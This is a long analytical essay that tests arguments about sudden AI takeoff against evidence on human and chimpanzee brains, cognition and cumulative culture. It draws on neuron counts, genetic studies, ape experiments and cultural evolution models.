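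Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could give a date, which is a weakness in both their positions. Christiano's view implies a crossover period when culture and genes were changing hominins at comparable rates, and the archaeological record should contain traces of it. Yudkowsky's view implies that the crossover was short. He pointed out that people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building simple AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, and suggested that the matching period for AI might be a month. But converting 10,000 years to a month assumes that the whole sequence shrinks in proportion, which is close to assuming the fast takeoff he wanted to establish.

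Quintin Pope has since questioned the parallel itself. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he doubts that AI research could speed up as sharply as human progress did when culture took over from biological evolution.

### The threshold in the 2025 book

The version of the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares published with their 2025 book is simpler than Yudkowsky's 2013 version. Its emphasis on size and shared anatomy is compatible with his earlier view that the important differences are algorithmic, since an algorithm can change without adding a new region to the brain. But the newer version could be read as saying that a brain three or four times larger was enough to produce human abilities, and that three or four times more computing power might therefore produce a similar jump in AI, which Yudkowsky did not argue in 2013.

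Yudkowsky's earlier paper mostly argues against sharply diminishing returns. He thought that steady returns, combined with increasing selection on intelligence, could explain the fossil record. The claim that there was a threshold is stronger, because it requires ability to rise steeply over some narrow range of brain improvement. The large gap between humans and chimpanzees doesn't establish that this happened. Gradual improvement over six million years would have left the same gap once the intermediate species died out.

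Their conclusion about AI is compatible with Christiano's objection if it claims only that a jump is possible, because he never denied that some path to general intelligence contains one. Forecasting a jump also requires assuming that AI developers will follow such a path even though they test their systems for usefulness at every stage.

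## How human and chimpanzee brains and minds differ

Equal volumes of brain can hold very different numbers of neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares the capybara, a giant South American rodent whose 75-gram brain has 1.6 billion neurons, with the capuchin monkey, whose 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion. A human brain has about 3.3 times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but we can't say whether that difference is modest until we know what the extra volume contains.

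### How many neurons

Neuroscientists used to count cells in thin slices of brain under a microscope and estimate the total from those counts. This works in a region that looks the same throughout, but most of the brain doesn't. Writing in Scientific American, Herculano-Houzel traces her method to researchers in the 1970s, who realised that every brain cell has one nucleus with a fixed amount of DNA, so they could calculate the number of cells in a brain from its total DNA. She decided to extract the nuclei instead. Her team cuts a brain into regions, breaks each region down into a liquid in which the nuclei float freely, and counts the nuclei in small samples to estimate the total. They distinguish neurons from other cells with a marker that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of most neurons.

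Using these counts, she found that brain mass within a group of mammals follows a power law:

brain mass = constant × (number of neurons)ᵃ

The exponent *a* is about 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain is about 35 times heavier, because its neurons are also bigger, while a primate brain is only about 11 times heavier.

Herculano-Houzel fitted the primate rule without human data, so she could test whether humans follow it. A primate brain of 1.5 kg should have 93 billion neurons, and her team counted an average of 86 billion in human brains of that weight. A rodent brain of the same weight would have 12 billion. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size.

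The rule fits the separate parts of the brain less well. It predicts 25 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet on which reasoning and language largely depend, but the count was 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, but it is a shortfall of more than a third. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons where the rule predicts 61 billion, so the total fits well partly because the two errors offset each other.

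The usual total for chimpanzees, 28 billion neurons in the brain, is a prediction from the primate rule. Herculano-Houzel repeats it in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). At least one study has actually counted neurons in the cortex. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* gives 3.7 billion neurons for half of one animal's neocortex, based on samples from 742 locations. The neocortex makes up nearly all of the cortex, and doubling the count gives 7.4 billion, close to an earlier estimate of 8 billion.

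| Measure | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 1,330 ml | 405 ml | 3.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion (predicted) | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 7.4 billion (one hemisphere, doubled) | 2.2 |

The human neuron counts are uncertain. The figure of 86 billion comes from four men's brains, which only narrows the true average to between 73 and 99 billion (Goriely, 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). Another group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with the most neurons in the second-lightest brain. Estimates for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Depending on the study, humans have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as the one chimpanzee measured. All of these ratios are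 modest, so the first step of the argument still holds.

An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, about three times the human total, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. This contradicts the prediction in Herculano-Houzel's 2013 chapter that humans would turn out to have more neurons than any other animal. Most of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only 5.6 billion. Neuron number can still explain human intelligence if cortical neurons are the ones that matter, as some researchers had already proposed, but humans have only about twice as many of those as chimpanzees.

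Herculano-Houzel suggests that having two or three times as many neurons could be enough to explain how human and chimpanzee abilities differ. Neurons work in combination, so ability might rise exponentially with their number, perhaps with thresholds along the way. But she also notes that, by the primate rule, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. The proportional increase was the same in both cases, yet gorillas don't build even simple huts. Either there is a threshold somewhere above the gorilla's neuron count, or something other than neuron number made the difference, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

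The energy that a larger brain needs may have kept hominin brains from growing sooner. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or about 516 for a human and 170 for a chimpanzee. A great ape already spends much of its day eating, and she doubts that it could find several hundred more kilocalories in raw food. She suggests that cooking provided enough energy for the larger brain.

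### Changes in layout and wiring

A brain can have the expected number of neurons and still connect them in a new way. The favourite candidate for such a difference was long the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people use for planning and decisions. *The prefrontal cortex* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the region covers 29 percent of the cortical surface in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Newer measurements of the region's share of brain tissue show a smaller difference, with the human share 1.2 to 1.7 times the chimpanzee share.

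However, *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal cortex holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Both findings could be true if human prefrontal neurons are more widely spaced, with more wiring between them. But the 2016 paper reports that the white matter, which contains the long-distance wiring, has the volume expected from other primates. Anatomists still disagree about whether the human prefrontal cortex is unusual or just large.

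The evidence for changes elsewhere is better. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* maps how much each part of a chimpanzee brain would have to stretch to match a human one. Parts of the frontal lobe grew most, along with other association areas, which combine information from several senses. Areas for vision and movement grew less than the brain as a whole. According to *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*, two left-hemisphere areas involved in speech, areas 44 and 45, are 6.6 and 6.0 times larger in humans than in chimpanzees, about twice the increase in total brain volume.

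The connections between brain areas also differ. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* compares the main fibre bundles in humans, chimpanzees and macaques, using brain scans that trace fibres by the movement of water along them. The greatest difference was in the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, rather than in the prefrontal cortex. In humans, the arcuate fasciculus extends much further into this gyrus. This bundle links the temporal and frontal lobes, and language depends heavily on it.

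At a finer scale, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes a human cortex with the same layers as other great apes and the same proportions of cell types within those layers. This supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about shared anatomy, but attributing the gap to size alone would still require showing that the changes in wiring didn't matter.

### A slower brain

Human brains also take much longer to mature. The main period in which neurons form connections lasts about 5 to 10 years in humans but only months in macaques, according to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*. Brain scans in *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation* show that the brain develops in the same order in both species, from sensory and motor areas to association areas, but in humans development continues well into adulthood.

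Macaques are much more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are, so these comparisons can't date the change to the last six or seven million years. Researchers made a closer comparison by turning human and ape stem cells directly into neurons and studying how they matured in culture, without the influence of a surrounding brain. *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans* reports that the cells had nearly the same basic electrical properties, but the human neurons started firing and signaling to one another later than the ape neurons. At least part of the delay therefore comes from the neurons themselves.

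Because the human brain develops slowly, experience has years to shape a child's neural connections, and much of that experience comes from other people. This makes it hard to separate the effects of brain architecture from those of culture. For an ape with no one to learn useful skills from, slower brain growth would mostly mean a longer period of helplessness.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

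The cortex grows from progenitor cells, which can either copy themselves or turn into neurons. If every progenitor copied itself once more before turning into neurons, the cortex would end up with twice as many neurons. A change in timing could therefore account for most of the difference between the chimpanzee's 7.4 billion cortical neurons and the human's 16 billion, without any new design. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that a human embryo makes almost 3 million extra neurons an hour, based on 8 billion extra neurons over roughly 112 days.

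The *NOTCH2NL* genes affect this timing. Their protein strengthens a signal that keeps progenitors copying themselves. The genes arose from a partial duplication of an older gene, *NOTCH2*. Several other primates have similar sequences, but only the developing human brain appears to make the protein, according to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*.

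*Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on *NOTCH2NL* in the brains of mouse embryos. Two days later, the embryos had more dividing progenitors of one type. Another team added a version of the gene to progenitors grown from human stem cells, and each produced more descendants and more neurons, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*. When the genes are removed, progenitors turn into neurons early, and fewer neurons result. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that people who lack copies of these genes can have abnormally small heads, and people with extra copies abnormally large ones. This evidence is weaker because the missing or extra stretch of chromosome usually includes other genes too.

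Two more human-specific genes have effects that match the anatomical differences. When researchers added *ARHGAP11B* to mouse embryos, neural progenitor cells multiplied and the normally smooth cortex sometimes folded. In marmoset fetuses, the gene enlarged the cortex. *SRGAP2C* acts later, on the connections between neurons. In mice, it makes them mature more slowly and grow more densely, much as they do in humans.

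Neanderthals had all three genes. The genes may help explain how both humans and Neanderthals came to differ from chimpanzees, but their presence can't explain why only humans survived. The experiments also don't show how much of the growth in hominin brains each gene caused. *NOTCH2NL* makes Yudkowsky's small genetic addition more believable, since a few duplicated genes can have a large effect on a cortex. But no one has yet shown that a cortex that gained neurons in this way would also gain a wide range of abilities.

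### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger and copying a solution. Children and chimpanzees each got about two thirds of the physical trials right, and orangutans got somewhat fewer. On the social trials, children got about three quarters right, while both ape species got about a third right.

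Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the view that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from others, not in general reasoning. If human brains were simply more powerful ape brains, the children should have outperformed the apes on both kinds of task.

But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, as *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes, while the children were toddlers. Human adults would have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tasks as well. The equal scores therefore show only that the human advantage in physical reasoning appears later than the social one, not that the two species reason equally well about physical problems. Humans also ran the social tests, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read another species' signals.

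At two and a half, a child's brain has already reached about four fifths of its adult volume and is more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. Yet the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. This also complicates the view that brain size is decisive, though the comparison may not be a fair test of size because the children's brains were still forming connections.

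Results from other animals make the tests seem even less sensitive to brain size. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found scores largely comparable to those of apes. A macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, so a chimpanzee should have more than four times as many. Ravens, with far smaller brains, also do about as well as great apes on similar tests. If a fourfold difference in neurons barely affects the scores, either neuron number matters less than Herculano-Houzel believes or the tests are too easy to reveal the benefits of a larger brain.

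Behaviour in the wild doesn't follow brain size closely either. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated only about two million years ago. Yet chimpanzees use many kinds of tools to get food, while bonobos hardly use any, according to *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*.

### Chimpanzees that beat students

Chimpanzees have sometimes appeared to outdo humans. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) flashed numerals on a touchscreen for a fraction of a second, covered them with white squares and rewarded anyone who touched the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu did this much better than university students when the numerals appeared most briefly.

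However, Ayumu had practised the task extensively and the students had not. When other researchers later gave people more practice, they matched him. Ayumu's result still shows that a chimpanzee can briefly hold a surprising amount in memory, but it doesn't show that humans gave up a better memory in exchange for language, as some readers of the 2007 paper supposed. Differences in experience can easily be mistaken for differences between species, so we should be equally careful when interpreting tests in which toddlers beat apes at understanding pointing.

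In newer experiments, apes have done things that many psychologists thought only humans could do. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda in which researchers hid food in one of several boxes. A chimpanzee received one clue, chose a box, then received a second clue and could change its choice. Some clues were weak, such as a rattle from a shaken box, and others were strong, such as a view of the food. The chimpanzees generally switched when the second clue was stronger and kept their first choice when it was weaker.

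In the hardest version, the experimenter undermined a clue the chimpanzee had already used. After something rattled in the first box, the experimenter pulled out a stone, and the chimpanzee immediately went to the second box. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that this is very hard to explain without some kind of reflection. An amoeba can follow chemical evidence of food without remembering why it preferred one direction or noticing that the reason has gone. Hanna Schleihauf thinks the remaining human advantage may be social, since people ask one another for reasons and improve their beliefs by arguing.

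Pretence was also thought to be unique to humans. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) pretended to pour juice between empty containers and asked Kanzi where it was. He usually pointed to the right place. With an imaginary grape, he was right in 68.9 percent of trials, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. The psychologist Paul Harris objected that Kanzi only followed a pretence that humans had begun, whereas two-year-olds routinely invent their own.

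Bastos and Krupenye infer that the ability probably goes back to the common ancestor of humans and bonobos, 6 to 9 million years ago. This is a broad inference from one very unusual animal. Kanzi had lived closely with people and learned to communicate with symbols. He died in March 2025, aged 44, but Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that the researchers hope to test apes without his upbringing. If those apes fail, Kanzi's success will be evidence that living with people can bring out abilities that apes don't develop in the wild.

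The social gap has narrowed too. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees look in anticipation to where a person wrongly believes an object is, even when the chimpanzees know it has been moved. That leaves learning from others as the best candidate for a large difference between individual humans and apes. AI Impacts said that evidence of radical human superiority could change its mind. Toddlers' social scores come closest so far, but I would not call a lead of about two to one radical, especially on tests run by humans.

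### Brain size and test scores among people

People with larger brains are only slightly cleverer on average, which may be surprising if size matters so much between species. Nave and colleagues (2019) analysed brain scans and test scores from more than 13,000 people in the UK Biobank health study and found a correlation of about 0.19 between brain volume and scores, well below the 0.3 that Yudkowsky used. Brain volume can therefore account for less than 4 percent of the variation in scores (0.19 squared).

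Results from other species are mixed. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, more neurons went with better performance in laboratory guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not in laboratory mice.

The threefold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees could still matter a lot, even though brain size is only weakly correlated with IQ among humans. If adult human brain volumes have a standard deviation of about 130 ml, a tenth of the average, a chimpanzee's brain is about seven standard deviations below the human mean. With a correlation of 0.19, extending a straight line through the human data would put a chimpanzee 1.35 standard deviations below the average score, at an IQ of about 80. Plenty of people with an IQ of 80 hold jobs and raise families, and all of them can talk, so the line doesn't capture what separates humans from chimpanzees.

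One reason is that differences in brain volume may reflect different things in the two comparisons. Across primate species, larger brains reliably have more neurons, but within a species they may not. Herculano-Houzel found no such link in preliminary work on rats, and Goriely saw none in the five women's brains. A person's brain volume also varies with body size, which may have little to do with how well the brain works. And every healthy person has human brain wiring, a long childhood and a language to learn, so comparing people can't show what these contribute.

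The weak correlation is therefore compatible with brain size having a large effect between species, and equally compatible with architecture or culture accounting for most of the difference. Extending the same straight line to larger brains would give a person with three times the normal brain volume an IQ of about 158, but we have no more reason to trust that extrapolation than the one down to chimpanzees.

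## Cumulative culture as an explanation of the gap

No single person could build a spacecraft. Its engineers rely on metallurgy, calculus and thousands of other things that earlier people worked out, and most of us would struggle to make even a decent stone axe without instruction. Many anthropologists therefore explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees by what humans learn from one another. On this view, our ancestors at some point became good enough at learning from others for knowledge to build up over generations, and technology then advanced with little further change in the brain.

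If cumulative culture explains the gap, brains still matter because people need them to learn, but most of the difference between twig tools and spacecraft comes from how long knowledge has been building up and how many people have added to it. The toddlers' high social scores in Herrmann's tests fit this view, though tests of individual children can't show whether social skills make technology accumulate.

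### How techniques accumulate

Someone first has to improve a technique, perhaps by accident. Others must then learn the new version and be willing to give up the old one. If enough of them do, the next improvement builds on this one. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* calls this "ratcheting", because a ratchet turns forward without slipping back.

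Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which the learner copies another's actions, from emulation, in which the learner sees what happens to an object and finds some way to get the same result. Emulation is often enough for cracking a nut, since the learner can see whether the nut has opened. It is less reliable when a step, such as soaking a poisonous seed overnight, has no visible effect. Teaching helps because someone with the skill can point out which steps matter and correct mistakes. With language, people can also describe a plant that is out of season or a danger that nobody present has seen.

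Some rough arithmetic shows why slightly better copying might have had enormous effects. Suppose a group's technology consists of *n* steps, and each step survives from one generation to the next with probability *q*. In each generation people also invent *a* new steps from scratch, plus *b* more for every step they already know, because old techniques suggest new ones. Then, per generation,

change in *n* = *a* + *bn* − (1 − *q*)*n*.

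Technology levels off at *a* ÷ (1 − *q* − *b*) steps if the copying losses, 1 − *q*, are larger than *b*, and keeps growing if they are smaller. The table uses *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02, values chosen only for illustration.

| Chance that a step survives a generation | What happens to technology |
|---|---|
| 90% | Levels off at about 1 step |
| 95% | Levels off at about 3 steps |
| 97% | Levels off at 10 steps |
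| 99% | Eventually doubles about every 70 generations |
| 100% | Eventually doubles about every 35 generations |

The threshold here is 98 percent. Chimpanzees could have every ability that humans use in copying, in a slightly weaker form, and still never get much beyond fishing for termites with twigs. However, nobody has measured these quantities for early hominins, and *b* probably depends on how many people there are and how inventive they are.

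### Three species and one puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Pushing a door sideways revealed a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the best one. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children got stickers that were larger and more attractive at each stage. Two individuals could work the box at once, and others could watch.

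| Group | Number tested | Time with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–4 | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22 in one year, 18 in the next | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four more chimpanzee groups, the researchers trained one female to solve all three stages in front of the others. This hardly helped.

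The children worked on the box together. They gave one another direct instructions 23 times ("push that button there") and handed over stickers they had won 215 times. They also tended to copy the action they had just seen. No chimpanzee or capuchin gave away a reward, and the researchers saw no clear case of teaching among them. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied what they saw. Seven of the eight who solved nothing had neither received such help nor mostly copied.

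Dean and colleagues also looked for other reasons why solutions might not spread among the animals. Having their food stolen might discourage animals that solved the box, dominant animals might keep others away from it, the group might ignore low-ranking solvers, or the animals might be satisfied with the carrot reward. They found little support for these explanations and concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and generosity together.

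The link between this package and the children's success is weaker than it looks. Children did better the more instruction they received (a correlation of 0.6), but they also did better the more often others took their rewards (0.8), and losing rewards presumably doesn't help a child learn to turn a dial. A child who spends a long time at the box has more stickers to steal and more chances to hear advice, so time at the box could explain several of the correlations.

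The experiment also had no control condition in which children worked alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, which Dean co-wrote, later included one and found that children can reach the final stage without social support. The box therefore didn't test cumulative culture on the strict definition, which requires a result that no individual could have invented alone. The children may have beaten the chimpanzees partly because they were better at solving the puzzle on their own.

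Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzees, raised a different problem in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*. The animals were working for food and the children for stickers, and she asked whether the children would have been as easy-going if the reward had been candy.

Other experiments with children give mixed results. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes a harder box with four levels, on which groups of children reached levels that children working alone did not. But the groups and the solitary children did not have comparable testing time. In the paper's own experiment, young children given an open-ended building task didn't improve on one another's work.

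Cumulative culture also requires learners to abandon a method that works for a better one. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of opening a box and then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched, although most did once the researchers had made the old method much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test with 167 children aged three to five. Most switched to the better method, though many later went back to the one they had learned first.

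### Skills that an animal can copy but not invent

Some researchers think that apes never copy know-how. Their "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis is that a chimpanzee can only acquire skills it could have invented alone. Watching others may draw its attention to the right place or object, but it works out the method for itself. If they are right, chimpanzee traditions could never become more complex than what one chimpanzee could invent.

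In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested this with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer back. For three months, about 75 balls lay near each of the two boxes, and no chimpanzee solved the problem. Thieves later took many of the recordings from this period, but caretakers had regularly checked whether any balls had gone in.

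The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Within about two months, 14 more chimpanzees had learned the skill, each after seeing it done at least nine times. By the study's cautious estimate, a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes learned at least 5.6 times as fast as a comparable one that had seen none. But one chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 successes and never managed one herself.

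The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that apes learn only what they could invent themselves, although three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could have found the solution. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also say more work is needed to establish whether the learners copied the actions or mainly learned what to use and where.

Bumblebees can apparently do something similar. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab earned no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting sugar under the blue tab as well. Yet 5 of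 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without getting that extra reward.

All five successful bees had partners that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned to open the box. An observer that follows close behind a squeezing bee makes much the same movements, so it could learn the sequence without imitating in the human sense. Only two of the successful bees later opened ten or more boxes alone. But if an insect can learn from others a skill that it apparently can't invent, this ability alone is unlikely to be what set humans apart.

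In both experiments humans designed the solution and trained the first animals, so no animal improved anything. Better evidence would come from the wild. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has drawn on more than 30 years of fieldwork to argue for a ratchet in wild chimpanzees. Some populations crack nuts with stone or wooden hammers or use elaborate methods to reach underground termites and honey. These techniques appear to build on simpler ones found in other populations. However, *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that researchers infer this history from present-day differences, because nobody watched the techniques develop.

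Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, investigated that history by comparing genetic traces of migration with the techniques found in different populations. Female chimpanzees usually move to another group when they mature, and can take skills with them. Some sites have a complex set of tools, while others have only the components or a simpler version. According to the University of Zurich, genetic markers show that migrating females linked such sites in the past. This is what we would expect if chimpanzees had carried simple techniques to new places and others had added to them. Connected populations may also live in similar habitats, which could produce some of the same pattern, but the genetic evidence still improves on comparing techniques alone.

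Whether only humans have cumulative culture now depends on how the term is defined. Chimpanzees and possibly bumblebees can learn things from others that they don't invent themselves, and wild chimpanzees have probably improved a few techniques over generations. As far as anyone knows, only humans have continued this process until almost everything they do depends on such techniques. The human advantage therefore looks more like a ratchet that works better than a wholly new ability, which is compatible with a threshold like the one in the table. Gunasekaram and colleagues think that early members of *Homo* began to move between groups more often and came to depend on exchanging techniques. If they are right, humans crossed the threshold partly through a change in social life rather than in individual intelligence.

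*Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises a more radical possibility, that repeated transmission could produce accumulation without special mental abilities. Researchers test this with chains of learners, in which each individual copies the previous one's output. But if transmission were enough, it would be hard to explain why chimpanzee traditions have remained so simple.

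### Stranded explorers

Stranded explorers also show how well people survive with human brains but without the local culture. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one demanding habitat. It cites John Franklin's British Arctic expedition, whose two ships became trapped in ice near King William Island in 1846. All 129 men died, in a region where Inuit families hunted seals, made warm clothing from skins and raised children.

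Henrich has also written about Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later prepared nardoo themselves, ate large amounts and grew steadily weaker. The plant contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they had probably missed steps in the traditional preparation that make it safer. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

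In the cultural niche account, people copy what successful neighbours do, including steps that seem pointless, often without knowing why the techniques work. Useful practices can improve even though nobody fully understands them. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gives individual understanding a much larger role. He argues that humans work out how animals, plants and objects behave, and devise traps, poisons and tools faster than other species can evolve defences against them. In his view, language and cooperation evolved along with this reasoning, because people who understand cause and effect have useful knowledge to share.

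The explorers' failures count against the idea that a human brain can quickly master any environment. They don't refute Pinker, who also thinks that people depend on shared knowledge. Someone may have reasoned out each part of the Inuit way of life before others copied it. Franklin's expedition is also an unfair test in some ways, because more than a hundred men, many of them probably ill, needed far more game in one place than a few Inuit families did.

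The opposite comparison would put a different brain in a human culture. The bonobo Kanzi comes close, since he lived among people but never gained an ordinary child's grasp of language or technology. The explorers had human brains and died because they lacked the right culture. A human brain and human culture therefore both seem necessary, but neither case shows which one changed when hominins began to pull away from other apes.

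### Brains and culture driving each other

Perhaps neither brains nor culture changed first, and each drove the other's growth. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues model this process in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They assume that larger brains have drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or have more offspring. In their simulation, individuals learn from their parents, by trial and error, or from successful members of the group. They may then move to another group, and what they know affects whether they survive.

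Knowledge can build up when animals copy accurately and can learn from several others who know different things. Larger brains then become more worthwhile because there is more to learn, and animals with larger brains preserve and add more knowledge. A longer childhood gives them time to learn it. This pathway, which humans followed, appears only under narrow conditions, which might explain why it is rare. One obstacle is that copying is of little use until someone knows something worth copying.

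To explain brain growth, Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. A growing stock of knowledge could have done the same, even if the algorithms didn't change. But the model treats brain size, complexity and organization as a single quantity, so we can't use it to determine whether size or architecture mattered more.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also predict that a species that relies heavily on social learning would evolve smaller brains if it lost knowledge or copied less accurately. Living people have smaller brains than their Pleistocene ancestors but collectively know far more, which seems to count against the hypothesis. However, Muthukrishna and colleagues allow for knowledge to keep growing through specialization and schooling after brains reach a biological limit. That could explain why brains stopped growing, though it doesn't explain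 why they shrank.

Cultural learning could even make individual intelligence less useful, because an animal that can copy a solution has less need to find one. Whiten (2017) points to this paradox in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* It is also uncertain whether teaching led to cumulative culture or resulted from it. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* interprets Dean and colleagues as saying that teaching and related skills produced cumulative culture. But once techniques had become too difficult to learn alone, parents would also have had more reason to teach.

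### Could the gain happen again?

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues for and against the objection that humans pulled ahead through a one-time gain in communication that an AI could not repeat. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better. If population or writing explains part of the human lead, less of it is due to better brains, and the return on a better brain might be smaller than the moon landings suggest.

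Yudkowsky has an imagined reader answer that the credit can't be divided neatly between brains and culture. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between connected brains, the reader argues, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. But a narrower form of the objection survives. Speech and writing let knowledge accumulate across people and centuries, and a species can start accumulating knowledge only once. A mind with a better brain than ours might be cleverer without gaining anything comparable.

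Yudkowsky replies that humans could be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it." A surgeon needs years to pass on a skill, and the student never learns all of it, whereas AIs might transfer complete skills and make thousands of copies of their best researcher. He then gives the objector's answer that going from no accumulation to 1 percent could multiply a civilization's achievements far more than going from 1 to 99 percent. A thousand people who pass on a little might achieve more than a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything might not achieve more than a hundred million who pass on a little.

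The earlier arithmetic partly supports both sides. Raising the survival rate of each step from 97 to 99 percent turns stagnation into growth, while raising it from 99 to 100 percent only doubles the growth rate. Over 700 generations, however, the slower rate multiplies technology about a thousandfold and the faster one about a millionfold. Perfect communication could therefore help a great deal, but only as knowledge accumulates. How long that takes depends on the time needed to pass knowledge on and build on it, which could be much shorter for software than for people. Once copying is perfect, growth can speed up further only with more or better inventors.

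Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press was followed by gains that seem greater than those from speech or writing, if humans had already crossed the important threshold. This is weak evidence, because China had printing by the ninth century and no industrial revolution followed, while in Europe population and science were growing at the same time.

Another supposed threshold is generality. Perhaps any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no further gains of this kind remain. Yudkowsky finds this less plausible than the argument about communication, since many people try to understand linear algebra and fail. In principle, a person with endless paper and patience could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand, but they still wouldn't understand what von Neumann understood.

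His general reply is that every gain happens only once. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet inventions keep coming. He is willing to believe that hominins crossed thresholds but doubts that all the large ones are behind us, especially since people can't add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own code. It would indeed be a strange coincidence if the first species to build a technological civilization were also close to the limit of what minds can do. But a sudden takeoff near the human level would also require that the next threshold lie just above that level and that crossing it bring a gain as large as the last one, and neither follows from this argument.

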